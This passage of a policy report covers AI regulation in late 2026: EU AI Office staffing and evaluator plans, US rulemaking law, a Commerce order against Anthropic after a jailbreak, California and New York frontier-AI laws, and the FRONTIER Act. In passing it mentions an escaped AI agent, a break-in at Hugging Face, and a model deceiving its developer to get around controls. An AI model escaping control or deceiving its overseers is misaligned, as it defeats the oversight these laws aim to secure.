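The US government's pressure is broader. When the EU fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act in July, President Donald Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". His threat did not concern the AI Act, but most leading model providers are American, so a large fine under the Act could well provoke a similar reaction. The Financial Times reported in November that the EU also wanted a global agreement on AI but had so far failed to win Trump over. Trump's threat and the EU's wish for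 an agreement may make the Commission more careful about which case it brings first, though neither is a legal reason to delay one.

The critics have a stronger case for early evaluations than for early fines. An evaluation carries no penalty and would test whether the Office can get the access it needs. A fine over the summer's incidents would be riskier, because the first judgment might depend on the exemption for testing and leave the Commission with less power than it now claims.

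### Staff and outside evaluators

The AI Office has few people for this work. The Next Web reported in late July that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people. A Commission official told Soares that the AI safety team had 38 people and the regulation and compliance team had 34, out of 145 staff. Five members of the European Parliament from different groups had warned the Commission in May that the Office's resources did not match its tasks.

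The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, which depend on the EU's budget for 2027. If all of them went to the safety and compliance teams, those teams would grow from 72 to 110 people, still well short of the 160 that Pour Demain, one of the organisations behind the November letter, recommended. Some of the new staff would presumably have to supervise AI systems, a task the July amendment added to the Office's work.

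Before August, the Office also needed companies' consent to access their models. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission can now demand access and is building its own secure test environments, etailment reports. By December, the Commission had not announced that it had used this power.

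Outside evaluators could make up for some of the missing staff if the Office can trust them. At a workshop in July, it showed experts from 19 organisations a draft system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. An evaluator should know the relevant field, such as hacking or biology, and be free of the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. On 21 October the European Commission published a report on the workshop and described its contents as the Office's current views, which may change. The scores would not bind anyone, but a provider that chose a low-scoring evaluator could expect questions about the choice.

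The next workshop, in January 2027, will cover "embedded" evaluators, independent experts with long-term access to a company's internal models, staff and documents, much like employees' access. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, asks who should grade these evaluators, whether they should see incident records and models the company uses only internally, and on what grounds a company could redact or delay their reports. The last question matters most for incidents like those of the summer. An embedded evaluator might well notice an escaped agent before the press does, but the AI Office would gain little if the company could hold back the report.

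## State laws and the limits on agency rules in the United States

No US federal agency has statutory power to set safety standards for the most capable AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, evaluates models for national security risks, but only under voluntary agreements with their developers, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that mostly require developers to follow safety frameworks they write themselves. Congress may still override these state laws.

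### How a US agency makes a binding rule

A US agency can make binding rules only if a statute authorises it to, and it normally follows the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 when making them. Suppose Congress had given an AI regulator this power, and the regulator wanted developers to test their most capable models for hacking ability before release.

1. The regulator publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and names the statute it relies on.
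2. Anyone may comment. The Act sets no minimum period, but agencies often allow 30 to 60 days.
3. The regulator answers the significant comments and publishes the final rule with its reasons. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later.
4. A developer that objects can ask a federal court to set the rule aside. It can argue that the regulator lacked the power, skipped a step or acted in an "arbitrary and capricious" way, as MetLife argued against the US stability council.

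Lawyers call the result a legislative rule, and it binds companies much as a statute does. Guidance is quicker to issue because the Act exempts it from notice and comment, but it lacks the force of law, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). If the AI regulator only recommended hacking tests, it could not fine a developer merely for skipping them. If it did so anyway, a court could treat the recommendation as a legislative rule and set it aside because the public had no chance to comment.

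An agency can skip the comment stage for "good cause", such as an emergency, but courts read that exception narrowly.

### What a federal AI statute would need to contain

Three recent Supreme Court cases affect how Congress would have to write the regulator's powers.

*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned a 2015 plan by the Environmental Protection Agency to cut emissions from power plants. The Clean Air Act required the agency to base its limits on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency took this to include moving electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. Six of the nine justices held that an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" for a decision of such economic and political importance, and that the phrase was too vague to provide it. An agency that used a general power, such as one over unfair business practices, to keep an AI model off the market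 would face the same objection.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended courts' 40-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Congress can still write a statute that leaves a choice to an agency. If a law required only "adequate" safeguards, a judge might decide what "adequate" means. If it required safeguards "that the regulator determines to be adequate", the judge would mainly check that the regulator had stayed within its limits and reasoned properly.

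A statute can also delegate too much power, because the Constitution requires Congress to guide an agency with an "intelligible principle". In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), an advocacy group used this argument against a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. Congress had not capped what the Federal Communications Commission could collect from telecoms companies for the fund. The Supreme Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three, because the statute described whom the fund should help and limited contributions to what was "sufficient". The Court also allowed a private company to calculate the sums, because the Commission had final authority over them.

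For an AI regulator's mitigation standards to survive, Congress would therefore be wise to include:

- an express power to require the most drastic measures, such as restricting a model or keeping it off the market;
- wording that leaves technical judgements, such as which tests are good enough, to the regulator;
- a definition of the risk and a principle for deciding how much of it is acceptable;
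- a final decision by the regulator wherever private experts do the testing.

Good drafting would protect only the power itself. The regulator would still have to justify each standard with evidence.

### An order to one developer without a rule

The government can sometimes bind a single company under an older statute. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide within hours. He thinks Commerce most likely used export-control law, which lets it tell a company by letter that it needs a licence. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without notice and comment.

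Officials were reacting to a jailbreak of Fable 5 that they believed could help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The order's legal basis was also doubtful, because US export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use software running on American servers. The Harvard Law Review adds that Commerce cited a provision on military-intelligence users from certain countries, although its order covered foreign nationals generally.

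No court settled the matter before Commerce lifted the order on 30 June. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak by then. Anthropic would have had difficulty challenging the order, because Congress exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's main provisions on rulemaking and court review. The EU's procedure for mitigation orders is slower, but it gives the provider a hearing and review by a court that can examine the Commission's evidence.

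Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order that asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review before release. Later in June, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the White House's request, without a formal order. A developer has a strong reason to agree to such a request when a rival has just lost two products.

### SB 1047, the bill California's governor vetoed

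California lawmakers tried to regulate the most capable models with SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have needed a way to shut a model down and a yearly outside audit. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

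The bill would have had a state agency update the compute threshold and write binding rules for audits, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. But the agency could have issued only guidance on how to prevent unreasonable risks. The bill itself would have banned risky releases, and the state's attorney general could have asked a court to enforce the ban.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but relies on disclosure and does not ban risky releases.

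### What the three state laws require

New York followed a similar path. In June 2025, its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The March 2026 amendment dropped the ban and copied much of California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that both states now require identical frameworks and model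 reports.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| When does it apply? | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Whom does it cover? | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The same |
| What must large developers publish? | A safety framework, and a report on each new model with a summary of its risk assessments | The same |
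| How soon must they report a critical incident? | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Does it require a yearly outside audit? | No | No |
| What is the highest fine? | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its requirements are similar to those of California's law, but it adds independent compliance audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The governor signed the law in July 2026, and large developers will be audited annually starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Audits make it harder for a company to ignore its framework unnoticed, but a compliance auditor can't raise the standard it checks against.

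The fines are small relative to the companies' revenue. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, New York's $3 million fine is 0.015% of that revenue, while the European Commission can impose a fine of 3%. Smaller developers of covered models must also report incidents in New York, but the fines apply only to large developers.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also defines an incident narrowly, counting loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably not qualify on that ground. It might qualify if the model had deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls and this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

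### Can a state agency add requirements?

California's Office of Emergency Services and Department of Technology cannot order developers to add a safeguard when a new risk appears. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and can accept equivalent federal reporting rules in place of the state's. The Department of Technology can recommend new definitions to the legislature.

New York went further with the RAISE Act, which creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, and lets it adopt rules to implement the law. The office may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", for example on what a developer must disclose after an incident. It could probably use this power to make developers report break-ins that injure nobody.

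An agency making rules under New York's RAISE Act probably could not require a particular safeguard or keep a model off the market. The examples in the Act all concern information, and New York courts are wary of agencies that make policy in the legislature's place. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health council's limits on indoor smoking, partly because lawmakers had repeatedly failed to agree on such limits. A rule against risky releases would be at least as vulnerable, since lawmakers removed that ban from the RAISE Act.

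The office has started with a registration portal and guidance. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a guide to the state's preparations as of November 2026, covers both and mentions no proposed regulations. In the guidance, the office asks large developers to file summaries of the risks from their internal use of models within 30 days of the end of each quarter. Large developers must also register their names, addresses and owners, but registration involves no safety test, unlike China's filing.

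The RAISE Act 2.0, a bill introduced in October 2026, would give the office authority it now lacks to limit the computing power that a developer uses for training or automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. State-licensed examiners would check companies' risk assessments, and the attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities (StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026)). Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that regulators still depend largely on what companies choose to disclose.

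### How a company's own framework becomes enforceable

Unlike the White House commitments of 2023, the RAISE Act requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and lets the attorney general seek a fine if the developer doesn't follow it. California's law works the same way.

Suppose a developer's framework promises that only vetted security researchers will have access to a model that solves 25% or more of a set of hacking tasks, but the developer then releases a model that solves 30% to the public. The attorney general can compare the test results with the promise and go to court. The state does not have to show that the model was dangerous or that 25% was a sensible limit, so the case is much easier to prove than a breach of a general duty of care.

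The weakness is that the developer chose the 25% limit itself, as it would under the EU's Code of Practice. It could also raise the limit before the release without any agency's approval, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days. California and New York also don't back the framework with a duty comparable to the one in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act.

Making promises enforceable may encourage companies to write vaguer ones, because a company can't easily breach a sentence that begins "we may consider". The RAISE Act limits this somewhat by requiring a description "in detail", so the attorney general could argue that an empty framework does not comply. A company can also keep its more ambitious promises in another document. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California's SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as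 a voluntary text. Two months later it dropped that policy's promise to pause, which was therefore probably never enforceable under SB 53, although the law forbids misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides, or pre-empts, conflicting state law. Congress has so far declined to pre-empt state AI laws in general. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill.

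President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws through the executive branch. In December 2025 he signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court, and he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws where the two conflict, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Neither document can repeal a state law. A policy statement is guidance, and after *Loper Bright* a court would decide for itself whether the underlying federal statute conflicts with the state law.

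Political pressure has had more effect. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court ruled. In Utah, a bill on frontier models died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

Industry's main argument for pre-emption is that following many different laws is costly. At a debate in December, Matt Schruers of the technology association CCIA called for "a harmonized national approach", while the Utah bill's author, Doug Fiefia, objected that even a three-year freeze on state laws is "a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The cost argument is fairly weak for frontier models, because California and New York require the same framework and a company can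 meet both incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. The argument would be stronger if New York alone began to limit computing power.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill on frontier models is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It uses the same compute threshold as the state laws. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. Somewhat smaller developers would need a public framework and a yearly audit. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives the maximum fine for a breach as $1 million per violation per day.

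Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules. The bill meets several conditions that the Supreme Court's cases suggest. It defines catastrophic risk, treats mitigation as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk, and requires notice and comment. Verification organisations would report their findings, but only the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model.

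The power to set mitigation standards is less secure. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) authorises "minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks", but each framework describes the thresholds its own developer uses. The Under Secretary could probably require every framework to cover hacking tests. If the Under Secretary set the limit at 25% for all developers, one of them could argue that Congress had authorised rules about what a framework must contain, not about which models may be sold. Adding a sentence to the bill could settle whether the power extends that far.

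The Under Secretary could also raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even if better training methods made smaller models just as dangerous. In the EU, the Commission can raise or lower its threshold.

The bill would let the Secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on such grounds, a limit that seems designed to prevent a repeat of June's export order.

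#### Prospects for the bill

As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, although a state could argue that duties already in force are not "new". The limit on computing power in New York's new bill falls outside all three areas, so it might survive unless a court found that it conflicted with the federal scheme.

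In November Trahan proposed to turn this clause into a floor, which would leave more protective state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Someone would then have to decide which law is more protective, which is easy when one sets a 72-hour deadline and the other a 15-day one, but much harder when they require different kinds of audit.

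Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and the president can veto them. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reported that in March the White House opposed creating a federal body to regulate AI broadly. The White House might more readily accept a regulator for only the largest models, but probably less readily if the bill no longer overrides stricter state laws.
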